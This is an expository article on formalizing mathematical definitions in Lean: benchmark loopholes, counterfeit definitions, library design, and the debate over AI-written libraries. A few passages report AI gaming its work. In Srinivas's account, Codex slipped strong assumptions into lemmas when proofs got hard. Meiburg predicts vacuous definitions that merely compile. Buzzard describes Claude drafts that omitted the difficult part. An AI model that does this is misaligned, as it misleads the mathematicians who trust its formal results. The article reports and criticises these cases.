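The left side counts the points of *C* with coordinates in *F*. On the right, ρ is the rank of the group of points on the Jacobian with coordinates in *F*, roughly the number of independent elements of infinite order.

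The file that lean-eval took over from the Annals Challenge includes a comment on the case where *C* has no point over *F*. The properties describe the Jacobian correctly only if *C* has such a point. If it has none, the left side of the inequality is 0, so the inequality holds whatever the solver chose as the genus and the Jacobian. If *C* does have a point, any two choices of Jacobian are isomorphic, so they have the same rank. The statement is therefore faithful even though one of its definitions may be wrong for some curves. This argument would not justify reusing the same holes in a theorem about curves without rational points.

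Another hole in the statement requires the solver to prove the Mordell–Weil theorem, that the Jacobian's points over *F* form a finitely generated group, because otherwise the rank might not make sense. The constant *c* is also a hole. No property determines it, and none should, since the theorem states only that some constant works.

In the Lean file, *c* may depend only on *g* and *d*. If the translator had also let it depend on the curve, the solver could have set *c* to the number of points on that curve, which Gerd Faltings proved finite in 1983. The formal theorem would then have been Faltings's, without the uniform bound that made the 2021 paper new.

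#### When any answer will do

Other problems in lean-eval have holes that work the same way as *c*. One asks whether the six-dimensional sphere can be given the structure of a complex manifold, long a famous open question. The solver must supply coordinate charts and prove that the changes of coordinates are holomorphic (differentiable in the complex sense). Any charts with this property answer the question. The leaderboard also lists this problem as solved by Axiom Math's prover.

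In another problem, the solver has to write a function that removes the quantifiers from a formula about real numbers. It might turn "some *x* has *x*² = *y*" into "*y* is not negative". The output must contain no quantifiers and must be true for the same real numbers as the input. Many functions have both properties, and any of them is acceptable.

The risk there is a mistake in the definitions around the hole. The translator had to define what a formula is and when it is true, and a wrong definition of truth could make the problem trivial. For instance, if no formula counted as true, the function could return any formula without quantifiers. The translator therefore added an "anti-vacuity guard", which requires the solver to prove that the formula in the example above is true exactly when *y* is not negative.

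### The analytic challenge

In the complex version, *Jacobian of a compact Riemann surface (Buzzard challenge)*, Buzzard asks the solver to define the genus and the Jacobian of every compact, connected Riemann surface. The definitions must satisfy many more properties than in the algebraic version, but these do not include a universal property.

These properties don't determine the Jacobian. Let *g* be the true genus of *X*, *J* its true Jacobian and φ the true map from *X* to *J*. The table lists the properties with *J* × *J* in place of *J* and 2*g* in place of *g*.

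| What the solver has to prove | Why the doubled version satisfies it |
|---|---|
| The genus is 0 exactly when *X* is topologically a sphere | 2*g* = 0 exactly when *g* = 0 |
| The Jacobian is a commutative group, with the topology of a compact Hausdorff space | The product of two such groups is another |
| It is a complex manifold whose dimension is the genus, and its group operations are holomorphic | The product has dimension 2*g* |
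| For each base point *P* there is a holomorphic map from *X* to the Jacobian that takes *P* to 0 | Use *x* ↦ (φ(*x*), 0) |
| That map is injective if the genus is positive | φ is already injective |
| A holomorphic map *f* from *X* to *Y* gives a holomorphic homomorphism *f*₊ from the Jacobian of *X* to that of *Y*, and this respects identities and composition | Apply the true *f*₊ to each coordinate |
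| It also gives one in the other direction, *f*\*, with the same rules reversed | Apply the true *f*\* to each coordinate |
| *f*₊(*f*\*(*a*)) is *a* multiplied by the degree of *f* | This holds in each coordinate |

The doubled version passes every row, and for a torus it gives genus 2.

Another incorrect definition gets the genus right. None of the properties requires the Jacobian to be connected, so a solver could replace *J* with two copies of it, *J* × ℤ/2, where ℤ/2 is the group with two elements. The map from the curve becomes *x* ↦ (φ(*x*), 0). On the extra coordinate, *f*₊ changes nothing and *f*\* multiplies by the degree of *f*. Degrees multiply when maps are composed, and the identity map has degree 1, so the rules for *f*\* still hold. The last row of the table also holds. But the Jacobian of a sphere now has two elements instead of one.

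Neither counterfeit saves a solver any work, since both begin with the true Jacobian. The condition that the map from *X* is injective mostly rules out easier ones. If the translator deleted it, a solver could assign genus 1 and the same torus as Jacobian to every surface except the sphere, and send every point of the surface to 0. Both *f*₊ and *f*\* would be the identity if *f* is not constant and neither surface is a sphere, and zero otherwise. This would satisfy the last row because the degree is also a hole, so the solver can define it to be 1 for every non-constant map.

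Here is what some extra conditions would do to the two counterfeits:

| Extra condition | Rejects *J* × *J* | Rejects *J* × ℤ/2 |
|---|---|---|
| A torus has genus 1 | Yes | No |
| The Jacobian is connected | No | Yes |
| *f*₊ agrees with *f* on the points of the curve | No | No |
| Sums and differences of points of the curve give the whole Jacobian | Yes | Yes |
| The universal property | Yes | Yes |

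Many mathematicians would think of the third condition, because the original list never connects *f*₊ with the map from the curve, but it would rule out neither counterfeit. The universal property is the one to add, because it comes with a proof that no other object can satisfy it. It would also have no gap in the complex version, since a non-empty Riemann surface always has a point to use as *P*.

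#### The June solution

The analytic challenge was solved first. The problem page credits the user rkirov with a solution on 11 June 2026. rkirov worked with Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 and drew on open-source contributions.

The construction that the challenge suggests uses integrals. A surface of genus *g* has *g* independent holomorphic 1-forms ω₁, …, ω_g, expressions that can be integrated along a path. Fix the base point *P* and take *x* to

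$$\left(\int_P^x \omega_1,\ \ldots,\ \int_P^x \omega_g\right).$$

The result depends on the path from *P* to *x*. Two paths differ by a closed loop, and the integrals around all closed loops form a lattice Λ in the *g*-dimensional complex space ℂ^g. Treating points of ℂ^g as equal when they differ by an element of Λ removes this dependence, and the resulting quotient ℂ^g/Λ is the Jacobian.

Comparator doesn't require this construction. The leaderboard would show the same green tick for ℂ^g/Λ, *J* × *J* and *J* × ℤ/2, so someone who wants to rely on the June definition has to read it or prove the universal property for it. There is some reason to expect the classical construction. Reservoir's *seiberg-witten*, which describes a Lean package on a problem in physics, says that a library called jacobian-challenge now includes Rado Kirov's development on Riemann surfaces. Part of the physics project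 builds on that library to prove that certain matrices of integrals have positive imaginary part. The challenge's properties don't mention those integrals, so the proof depends on how the Jacobian was built.

### Concepts without a universal property

Many new definitions, such as "Sidon set", "reductive" and "nil", describe a condition instead of an object, so they have no universal property to prove. The closest substitute is a proof that the new definition is equivalent to an independent one, because if either is right, both are. The last test lemma for Sidon sets, which replaces sums with differences, is an example.

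Such a proof can take a lot of work. For the two descriptions of "modular" that Asher compared in the Fermat project, it would mean proving a substantial theorem.

#### Matching an encoding

Translators often replace a complicated object with a few numbers. The natural test of such an encoding is a bijection, a one-to-one match between the encoded objects and the real ones. *Mapping Uncharted Symmetries* (Cainelli, Luccioli and colleagues, 2026) studies noncrossing partitions. A partition divides the numbers 1 to *n* into blocks. It is noncrossing if, when the numbers are placed in order around a circle and the members of each block are joined, the resulting shapes don't overlap.

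The paper looks mainly at partitions with *n* − 2 blocks. These have either one block of three or two blocks of two, with every other number in a block by itself. The paper writes the pairs as *ab* | *cd*, with *a* < *b*, *a* < *c* and *c* < *d*. This correctly labels a partition already known to be noncrossing. But if a translator took the three inequalities as the definition, 13 | 24 would qualify even though its two chords cross, and for *n* = 4 there would be seven objects instead of six. The translator would then get stuck on 13 | 24 when trying to prove the bijection.

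The paper also connects its partitions with an older model, parallelogram polyominoes, which are shapes made of unit squares. Cainelli and colleagues translate two known statistics (numbers attached to each object) from polyominoes to partitions. They prove in Lean that several pairs of statistics on partitions, old and new, produce the same polynomials, the *q*,*t*-Narayana polynomials, which come from representation theory.

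One of those pairs is called skip and leap. Skip counts the numbers that a block passes over, so it is 2 for 14 | 23. Cainelli and colleagues found an explicit bijection that exchanges the two statistics. List the four numbers in the blocks of two in increasing order as *a* < *b* < *c* < *d*, or repeat the middle number of a block of three. The bijection is then

$$(a,b,c,d) \mapsto (d-c,\ b+d-a-c,\ d-a,\ d).$$

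For two pairs, the map also has to swap the nested and side-by-side arrangements. It takes 12 | 34, with skip 0 and leap 2, to 14 | 23, with skip 2 and leap 0. The map gives the first combinatorial proof that the polynomial is symmetric in *q* and *t*. The Lean code verifies it for every *n*.

Matching the polynomial is a strong test of "leap", but it doesn't uniquely determine the statistic. The search that found leap also found another statistic, skew, which has the same distribution. For 12 | 45 and 23 | 45, leap gives 4 and 3, while skew gives 3 and 4, so each value occurs equally often under both statistics. A translator who mixed up the two would pass any test that only counts how often each value occurs. To detect the mistake, they would have to compare the values on individual partitions.

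#### How equivalent definitions can share an error

A proof that two definitions are equivalent doesn't show that either is right. Both may rely on the same mistaken ingredient. Köthe's conjecture, which Aria mistranslated because `Ideal R` in mathlib means left ideals, gives an example. Its hypothesis is that a ring has no non-zero nil two-sided ideal. A careful translator might write this in two ways and ask for a proof that they agree:

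```lean
def NoNil (R : Type*) [Ring R] : Prop :=
  ∀ A : Ideal R, (∀ y ∈ A, IsNilpotent y) → A = ⊥

def NoNil' (R : Type*) [Ring R] : Prop :=
  ∀ a : R, a ≠ 0 → ∃ y ∈ Ideal.span {a}, ¬ IsNilpotent y
```

The second version requires that the ideal generated by any non-zero element contain an element that isn't nilpotent. This is equivalent to `NoNil`. If some non-zero ideal is nil, choose a non-zero *a* in it, and the ideal generated by *a* is nil too. In the other direction, the ideal generated by a non-zero *a* is non-zero, so by `NoNil` it can't be nil. The argument works for both two-sided and left ideals, so Lean would accept it even if both definitions used the wrong kind of ideal.

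It helps to write the second definition from more basic ingredients. The two-sided ideal generated by *a* consists of all finite sums

$$r_1 a s_1 + r_2 a s_2 + \cdots + r_m a s_m,$$

where the *r*'s and *s*'s are any elements of the ring. So the translator could require that for every non-zero *a*, some sum of this form is not nilpotent. This version never mentions `Ideal`, so it can't inherit the mistake.

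Suppose the translator asks a solver to prove that it is equivalent to `NoNil`. One direction is easy, because every two-sided ideal is also a left ideal. The other direction, that a ring with no non-zero nil two-sided ideals has no non-zero nil left ideals, is Köthe's conjecture. A consistency check that should have taken a few lines is therefore as hard as the problem itself, which is a good reason to look up what `Ideal R` means.

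## Human review and admission to a shared library

Automatic checks and test lemmas catch many bad definitions, but a reviewer still has to read the definitions that pass. How much the reviewer has to read depends largely on how the project organizes its code.

### Making less to read

The Carleson project keeps its main theorems and everything they depend on in one 170-line file, so a reader can skip more than 99% of the code. Becker and colleagues add that about a quarter of those lines are basic definitions on their way into mathlib, whose reviewers will check them again.

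A short file can still be dense. The general theorem lists `KernelProofData` as a single assumption, but it bundles a measure, a bound on a constant, a family of functions and a kernel, each with its own conditions. This saves the team from repeating the hypotheses in many lemmas, but a reader has to look up the definition and check every part.

The team also has indirect evidence that the file is right. Their general theorem implies Carleson's original one, which needs only one definition beyond mathlib. This deduction would have failed if the general definitions had accidentally excluded the real line or if the theorem's conclusion had been too weak, but it would still have worked if a definition had excluded only some more exotic space.

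A smaller project shows how a reviewer can shorten such a file. Johannes Schmitt, who had never used Lean, reports in *AI-discovered proof on psi-integrals (with Lean formalizat.)* (2025) that he had Claude Code and ChatGPT formalize the combinatorial half of a new theorem in geometry. He counted about five definitions and one theorem that he cared about. When Eric Vergo sorted the code, around 18 declarations ended up in `Definitions.lean`. Kim Morrison asked for a prominent warning that nobody can trust the main result without reading that file, then looked for things to remove from it.

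The theorem is about lists of whole numbers with a fixed total. One of the definitions was a function that moved one unit from one entry of a list to another. The function had to return a valid list, so it came with supporting lemmas that a reader also had to get through. Morrison suggested using a relation instead, in which one list is a modification of another if one entry is smaller by 1, a second is larger by 1, and the rest agree. Both lists are already valid, so the definition needs no supporting lemmas.

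### Five hundred definitions

At the other extreme, the LeBrun–Salamon formalization of October 2026 has about 240,000 lines of Lean. Daura Serrano and colleagues needed around 500 definitions that mathlib lacks just to state their theorem and the results it assumes. They describe checking the assumed results by hand as tedious but manageable, though they don't think checking the definitions by hand is manageable.

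To estimate the review work, the team had GPT-6 Astra assess a sample of 50 definitions. It classified seven as needing deep review, and the team estimates that roughly 40 to 50 do in total. But seven in 50 scales to about 70 in 500, and with a sample this small the true number could be between about 35 and 130. The estimate also depends on the model correctly identifying the difficult definitions.

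The team relied mainly on audits by models. The agents that wrote the code regularly checked new parts of it for errors of meaning. At the end of the first phase, when the theorem still assumed 48 results from the literature, the team gave an Astra agent several hours to attack the code. The agent could succeed in two ways:

- It could prove the conjecture in quaternionic dimension 15, one dimension beyond what the team believed anyone could reach.
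- It could find a counterexample to one of the assumed results.

The first target was well chosen because many different errors would make it provable. If no manifold satisfied the definitions, the conjecture would be vacuously true in dimension 15 as well. If the assumed results contradicted each other, they would also imply the conjecture in that dimension. An agent that exploited either error would have produced a proof that Lean could check, which is much better evidence of an error than a model's opinion.

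The agent didn't prove the conjecture in dimension 15, but it found that two of the assumed results were wrong. The team had correctly translated one from a published statement that was itself false, and had mistranslated the other. The earlier audits had missed both errors. Neither would have led easily to a formal contradiction, so checking for contradictions would probably not have caught them. The team fixed both and then replaced most of the assumed results with Lean proofs, leaving 16 or 17 still assumed, depending on the dimension.

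Comparing the code with a late draft of the paper also revealed small errors in the paper. Daura Serrano and colleagues take this as a sign that the formal theory isn't vacuous, since they wouldn't expect a vacuous theory to differ from the paper in sensible ways.

The team accepts that errors may remain in the definitions or the assumed results. Any such error would have to be subtle enough for the model to miss and still allow a large amount of normal-looking mathematics to be proved. The team considers this no more likely than a mistake in their informal proof. That judgement is reasonable, but the audits are not all independent of one another, because Astra did several of them. In the test by Feng and colleagues, Astra found every defect in only about a third of faulty translations. An expert review of the 50 or so hardest definitions would add a different kind of evidence, as would the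 example manifolds that the team still hopes to construct.

### Faithful definitions that are hard to use

A reviewer for a shared library also has to ask whether other people can build on a definition, because they may not be able to even when its meaning is exactly right.

The tournament from the beginning is an example. `Tournament V` treats every element of the type `V` as a player. Here is a natural proof that every finite tournament has a king:

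1. Remove a player *v* and find a king *k* among the rest.
2. If *k* beats *v*, directly or through one intermediary, then *k* is a king of the whole tournament.
3. Otherwise *v* beats *k* and everyone *k* beats. Every other player loses to someone *k* beats, so *v* is a king.

On paper this takes three lines. In Lean, the tournament without *v* has a different type of players, so *k* isn't an element of `V` and the proof has to convert back and forth. A definition with a set of players inside a larger type avoids this:

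```lean
structure TournamentOn (V : Type) where
  players : Set V
  beats : V → V → Prop
  mem : ∀ a b, beats a b → a ∈ players ∧ b ∈ players
  asymm : ∀ a b, beats a b → ¬ beats b a
  total : ∀ a ∈ players, ∀ b ∈ players, a ≠ b → beats a b ∨ beats b a
```

Removing a player now just makes the set smaller, but users have to keep proving that elements are in `players`. The change also makes a new mistake possible. If a translator copies the old definition of `IsKing` and forgets to restrict it to `players`, nobody is a king whenever `V` contains a non-player.

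Mathlib's graphs went through the same change. Gusakov, Nelson and Watt explain in *Structuring Definitions in Mathematical Libraries* (2025) that the original definition, from around 2020, made every element of a type a vertex. This was correct, but graph theorists constantly delete vertices and contract edges, and each operation produced a graph on a new type. In May 2025 mathlib gained a second definition, with a set of vertices and a set of edges. Unlike the first, it also allows several edges between the same two vertices.

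Some faithful definitions don't fit the way Lean handles types. A graded ring is a ring split into pieces A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on, such that multiplying an element of Aᵢ by one of Aⱼ gives an element of Aᵢ₊ⱼ. Polynomials graded by degree are the standard example. Suppose each piece is its own type, and *x*, *y* and *z* belong to Aᵢ, Aⱼ and Aₖ. Then (*xy*)*z* belongs to the piece numbered (*i* + *j*) + *k*, and *x*(*yz*) to the piece numbered *i* + (*j* + *k*). Lean doesn't automatically treat these as the same type, so it rejects the equation (*xy*)*z* = *x*(*yz*) before anyone can try to prove it. The formalization of graded rings solved this by pairing each element with its index.

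The continuous functional calculus took more attempts. It lets mathematicians apply a function such as the square root to a matrix or an operator *a*. If *a* is a diagonal matrix, this means applying the function to each diagonal entry. Only the function's values on the spectrum of *a* matter (for a matrix, these are its eigenvalues), so Anatole Dedecker and Jireh Loreaux first wrote a definition that accepts only continuous functions on the spectrum. As Gusakov and colleagues point out, it was mathematically correct. But anyone with an ordinary function on the complex numbers had to restrict it and supply a proof of continuity every time. Even the basic rule

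$$(g \circ f)(a) = g(f(a))$$

was awkward, because the two sides involve functions on two different spectra.

Dedecker and Loreaux added a version that accepts any function on the complex numbers and returns 0 if the function isn't continuous on the spectrum. This version is much easier to use, but the 0 is an arbitrary value of the kind that caused the problem with `MeanZero`, so a translator who builds a statement definition on this version has to remember the continuity condition. Later versions extended the definition to real matrices, among other cases. For matrices, Lean could then obtain the required map in two ways that it didn't recognise as equal, so the final version asserts only that a suitable map exists.

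Sometimes the best definition includes redundant information. A matroid generalizes linear independence and can be defined by its independent sets or by its bases, since each determines the other. Mathlib's definition includes both, along with a condition that links them. The reviewer has a little more to read, but users don't have to derive one from the other.

Gusakov and colleagues advise people to pick a definition, test it by proving theorems, and expect to rewrite it. Buzzard's group needed three attempts to get schemes right and three more for group cohomology.

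### An expert reviews an agent's definitions

Ilin and Nugent (2026), in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, tested how well an agent designs definitions that other people can use. They chose Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, under which a space's cohomology groups, which are algebraic invariants, are zero above its dimension. They wrote the Lean statement themselves, using only mathlib's definitions, then gave Claude Code an excerpt from the standard textbook and instructed it to follow the proof there.

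The agent finished in nine working days in March and April 2026, after writing about 5,000 lines of Lean. One of the two researchers, an expert on Lean and mathlib, then spent a week reviewing the code as if it were a contribution to a library. They turned the review into a checklist, which agents worked through for about two weeks. The same expert then reviewed the result.

The expert was impressed by the proof but approved of only one of the agent's 62 definitions, a construction for closed sets that mathlib already had for open sets. The agent had given it a sensible name and useful lemmas, probably by copying mathlib's version.

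This does not mean that 61 definitions had the wrong meaning. They were proof-only definitions, the theorem was correct, and the complaints were about reuse:

- **Too specific.** The agent defined finitely generated subsheaves only for sheaves of abelian groups on a topological space. The idea also makes sense for sheaves of rings and in more general settings, and a library would start with the general version.
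- **Redundant.** One definition, with a name 42 characters long, was equivalent to mathlib's `sheafSections`. Another just meant "*n* is less than the dimension". Two others were essentially the same definition under different names.
- **Cut off from existing lemmas.** The agent gave mathlib's `Order.height` a second name for use with certain closed sets. It used the keyword `def`, which Lean doesn't automatically look through, where `abbrev` would have let mathlib's theorems about height apply directly.

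A redundant definition wastes space and can also make proofs fail. Someone might prove that it equals mathlib's version and then replace one with the other. If each has its own attached structure, the two structures may not match in the way Lean needs, and the next step then fails with a confusing error.

The second review found that the agents had handled specific requests well. They renamed files, generalized theorems and removed unnecessary hypotheses, even when this meant rewriting a lot of code. But they found almost no further improvements of the same kind when asked to look for them on their own, and the definitions hadn't noticeably improved.

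The agents had mixed results with supporting lemmas. Mathlib had a definition of sheaf cohomology but few facts about it, so the agents had kept unfolding the definition. After the review, they collected the facts in one file, and later proofs became much cleaner. But they added a lemma whenever a proof needed one, and the file grew to almost 800 lines of mostly narrow results. They did better with the dimension of a space, a much simpler concept.

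Ilin and Nugent attribute the pattern to what an agent can check. An agent can tell whether an old name is gone or a theorem now has fewer hypotheses, but whether a definition is good depends on developments that don't exist yet, which no compiler can test.

This evidence comes from one theorem, with models from the spring of 2026 and a reviewer who was also an author. The agent's instructions were to prove a theorem, not to build a library, so it had little reason to write general definitions at first. It had more reason after the review, so the lack of improvement is the more informative result. Most of these complaints hardly matter to a translator with a single question.

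### Who should write definitions

In December 2025, in the discussion of Schmitt's theorem, Buzzard wrote that he had always resisted trusting AI to formalize definitions. Schmitt agreed that AI wasn't reliable enough to build theories unsupervised, and suggested that people formalize the main definitions and statements while AI fills in everything between them. Vergo wanted the same rule for the foreseeable future. Under this proposal, proofs only have to compile, while definitions and statements have to meet a high standard.

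Two months later, Buzzard (2026) argued the other side in *sloplib*, asking what would go wrong if AI systems added poorly written code to a copy of mathlib and also maintained the copy. He presented this as a thought experiment and expected people to reject it. He asked because AI was solving Erdős problems but couldn't attempt the Langlands programme, since nobody could state its problems in Lean. He thought a machine-built library might supply the missing definitions in months, whereas mathlib would take several years. People would still check the important definitions, but he didn't expect the checking to take long.

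Chris Henson, who works on formal computer science, expected human review to take a lot of work, because he already spent much effort checking definitions that AI had helped to write. The amount of work depends on the concept. Reading the Carleson file might take an expert a day or so, but the 500 definitions behind the LeBrun–Salamon theorem would take far longer.

#### The case for building quickly

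Alex Kontorovich passed on Christian Szegedy's argument that mathematics is robust. When mathematicians get a definition wrong at first, they notice because later theorems don't work. By the same argument, an AI system that defines "group" incorrectly will run into trouble and fix it.

The Fermat project supports this argument, since its proof tested the agents' definitions. But people find an error in a definition only if they try to prove a theorem that the error would break, and a definition written for one question may never be used in such a proof.

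Bryan Wang argued, more practically, that people were going to produce AI-written Lean anyway, and that one shared library would be better than many diverging private ones.

Terence Tao pointed to the Equational Theories Project as an existing example of something similar. The project settled 22 million possible implications between more than 4,000 algebraic laws, and had about 600,000 of the results formalized in Lean. Computers produced almost all the proofs, and few of the proofs give a person any insight. The project supports mass-produced proofs more than mass-produced definitions, because the laws are equations about a single operation and a reader can understand them at a glance.

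#### The case against

Several people thought the plan would fail at the definitions. Rothgang found it hard to believe that AI could supply them in months, because finding the right definition is the hardest part of the work in differential geometry. He repeated the point in *Autoformalization at scale*, replying to Buran (2026), and added that definitions need experimentation as well as human review.

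Alex Meiburg expected that if the only rule were that code must compile, an agent would soon submit a definition called `greatestTwinPrime` whose condition never mentions a pair of primes. The next agent would build on it, and models that see poor definitions are more likely to write poor ones. Meiburg thought the experiment would be worth trying only if people at least checked that each definition meant something.

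Shreyas Srinivas spent under three hours directing Codex, running GPT-5.2, to formalize a famous impossibility theorem about distributed computing. The definitions went smoothly at first. When the proofs became difficult, the model added very strong assumptions to important lemmas. After he objected, it moved the assumptions elsewhere or changed the definitions. Comparator would catch any such change to a definition used in the theorem's statement.

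Loreaux, who helped write the functional calculus, argued that such a library would serve only one purpose of formalization, checking that theorems are true, and would do so poorly because mathematicians would still have to vet the definitions. Martin Dvořák suggested banning new public definitions, so that AI could add only theorems about concepts already in mathlib. Loreaux replied that this wouldn't get very far. The ban would not help at all with questions about concepts that mathlib lacks.

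Other objections would apply even if the machine-written definitions were perfect. Filippo Nuccio worried that people would lose the shared knowledge of how to build a formal library, which they acquire through mathlib's steep learning curve. Patrick Massot was willing to assume that AI might one day write a better mathlib than people can. He called this a dystopia because, in his view, the point of pure mathematics is the pleasure people take in understanding it and building it together.

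#### Buzzard's later view

Buzzard was optimistic about the experiment for about a day. On 5 February he posted Brian Conrad's advice on defining reductive groups, along with a Claude draft that left out the difficult part. He concluded that AI was clearly not ready, and that reviewing its attempts might take him longer than writing the definition himself. Two later attempts with Claude produced definitions under which every group was reductive.

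His view had shifted somewhat by September, when Anthropic quoted him as calling AI-written formalizations robust enough to build on. That remark followed the Fermat project, where every new definition was used only in the proof. It is consistent with the division of labour that Schmitt proposed, and it isn't an endorsement of unreviewed definitions in a theorem's statement. The *Annals* statements that his team published in August use definitions that people wrote or reviewed.

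### Where a definition can go afterwards

Once a definition has served its purpose, the translator can leave it in the project it was written for, send it to an archive or a machine-written library, or try to get it into mathlib.

#### Leaving it in the project

This takes the least work, and it is enough to check one theorem if the file stays available with the versions of Lean and mathlib it needs. The code will usually stop compiling as mathlib changes. Morrison and Johan Commelin had planned a repository called merely-true that would accept such code. Whenever mathlib moved to a new version of Lean, the maintainers would delete every file that no longer compiled. Floris van Doorn called this the project's most "genius" rule, because it would show which AI-written code is robust and encourage people to build tools for repairing the rest.

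#### Archives

Lean Pool is an archive of Lean projects that Vasily Ilin, of the vanishing-theorem study, created with Justin Asher. It held 406 projects and 14.9 million lines of Lean in late 2026, according to *lean-pool*. The archive accepts work by people or AI and keeps it compatible with the latest mathlib. It relies on automatic checks and a language model's review, whereas mathlib uses human reviewers. Most of the projects are independent of each other, so two of them can define the same concept differently.

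An archive like Lean Pool suits overly specific code. Ilin and Nugent note that an agent can search thousands of narrow lemmas for the one it needs, which a person would find hopeless. But Lean Pool accepts only finished work, without any `sorry`, so a translator who has written definitions for an open question can't submit them together with the unproved statement.

#### Tau Ceti

Tau Ceti is the closest thing to the library that people argued about in February, but it has more safeguards than the one in Buzzard's thought experiment. The Lean FRO is incubating it with the Mathlib Initiative, which supports mathlib and, according to the Lean FRO, launched in September 2025. People decide what it should formalize, and AI systems write and review the code.

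The reviewing models follow published instructions to look for mistranslations, vacuous statements and difficulties that a contributor has moved elsewhere instead of solving. Other instructions cover generality, naming and whether the supporting lemmas are useful, which were the weak points in Ilin and Nugent's study. The organisers also compare reviews to find out which models and instructions work best. A contribution can add at most 3,000 lines and can't depend on another that is still waiting.

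Tau Ceti's organisers say that AI-written definitions start out untrustworthy, and they don't expect the first review to change that. Like Szegedy, they expect trust to come from later theorems that use the definitions and connect them to other parts of mathematics. They are also working on tools for auditing long chains of definitions. They haven't published a count of the library's faithful definitions, so there is no measure yet of how well the process works.

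Tau Ceti may be most useful to a translator for the concepts that a missing definition depends on. Its organisers want it to cover the standard background that graduate students in a subject would know, and leave recent research results to separate projects. They won't submit anything to mathlib themselves, but mathlib's contributors are free to adapt Tau Ceti's code.

#### Mathlib

Getting a definition into mathlib gives it the most scrutiny and the most users, but it is slow. The Carleson team finished its project in July 2025 and planned to move about 9,600 lines into mathlib. More than a year later, the work was still going on. Reviewers had accepted 111 contributions, and five more were waiting. Joseph Myers suggested in the sloplib thread that half the work on a contribution may come after its author submits it.

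Part of that work is agreeing on a single form for each concept. In *Mathlib as a source of definitions*, a thread begun by Chow (2025), Oliver Nash explained why having several equivalent versions scales badly. If a lemma has five assumptions and each can take two forms, the lemma has 32 versions, and a user who needs one of them has only about a 3% chance of finding it in the library.

Buzzard would like mathlib to become the standard source for every definition in use. James Hanson objected that mathlib often makes choices for technical reasons that mathematicians wouldn't recognise. It has separate definitions for groups written with multiplication and groups written with addition, for example, and two versions of the dual of a Banach space where analysts see one object with two topologies. Timothy Chow's example was the zeta function, which is infinite at 1 on paper, but which mathlib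 assigns the value

$$\zeta(1) = \frac{\gamma - \log 4\pi}{2},$$

where γ is Euler's constant. A definition that enters mathlib may therefore come out looking less like the textbook's, and a translator who adopts it has to check for conventions like these.

Review may also change the definition after somebody has used it. A theorem proved with the translator's original version is still about that version, and carrying it over to mathlib's version requires a proof that the two are equivalent. For a hastily written definition, this proof may be the most thorough check it ever gets, because it compares the translator's wording with one that several experts have debated.
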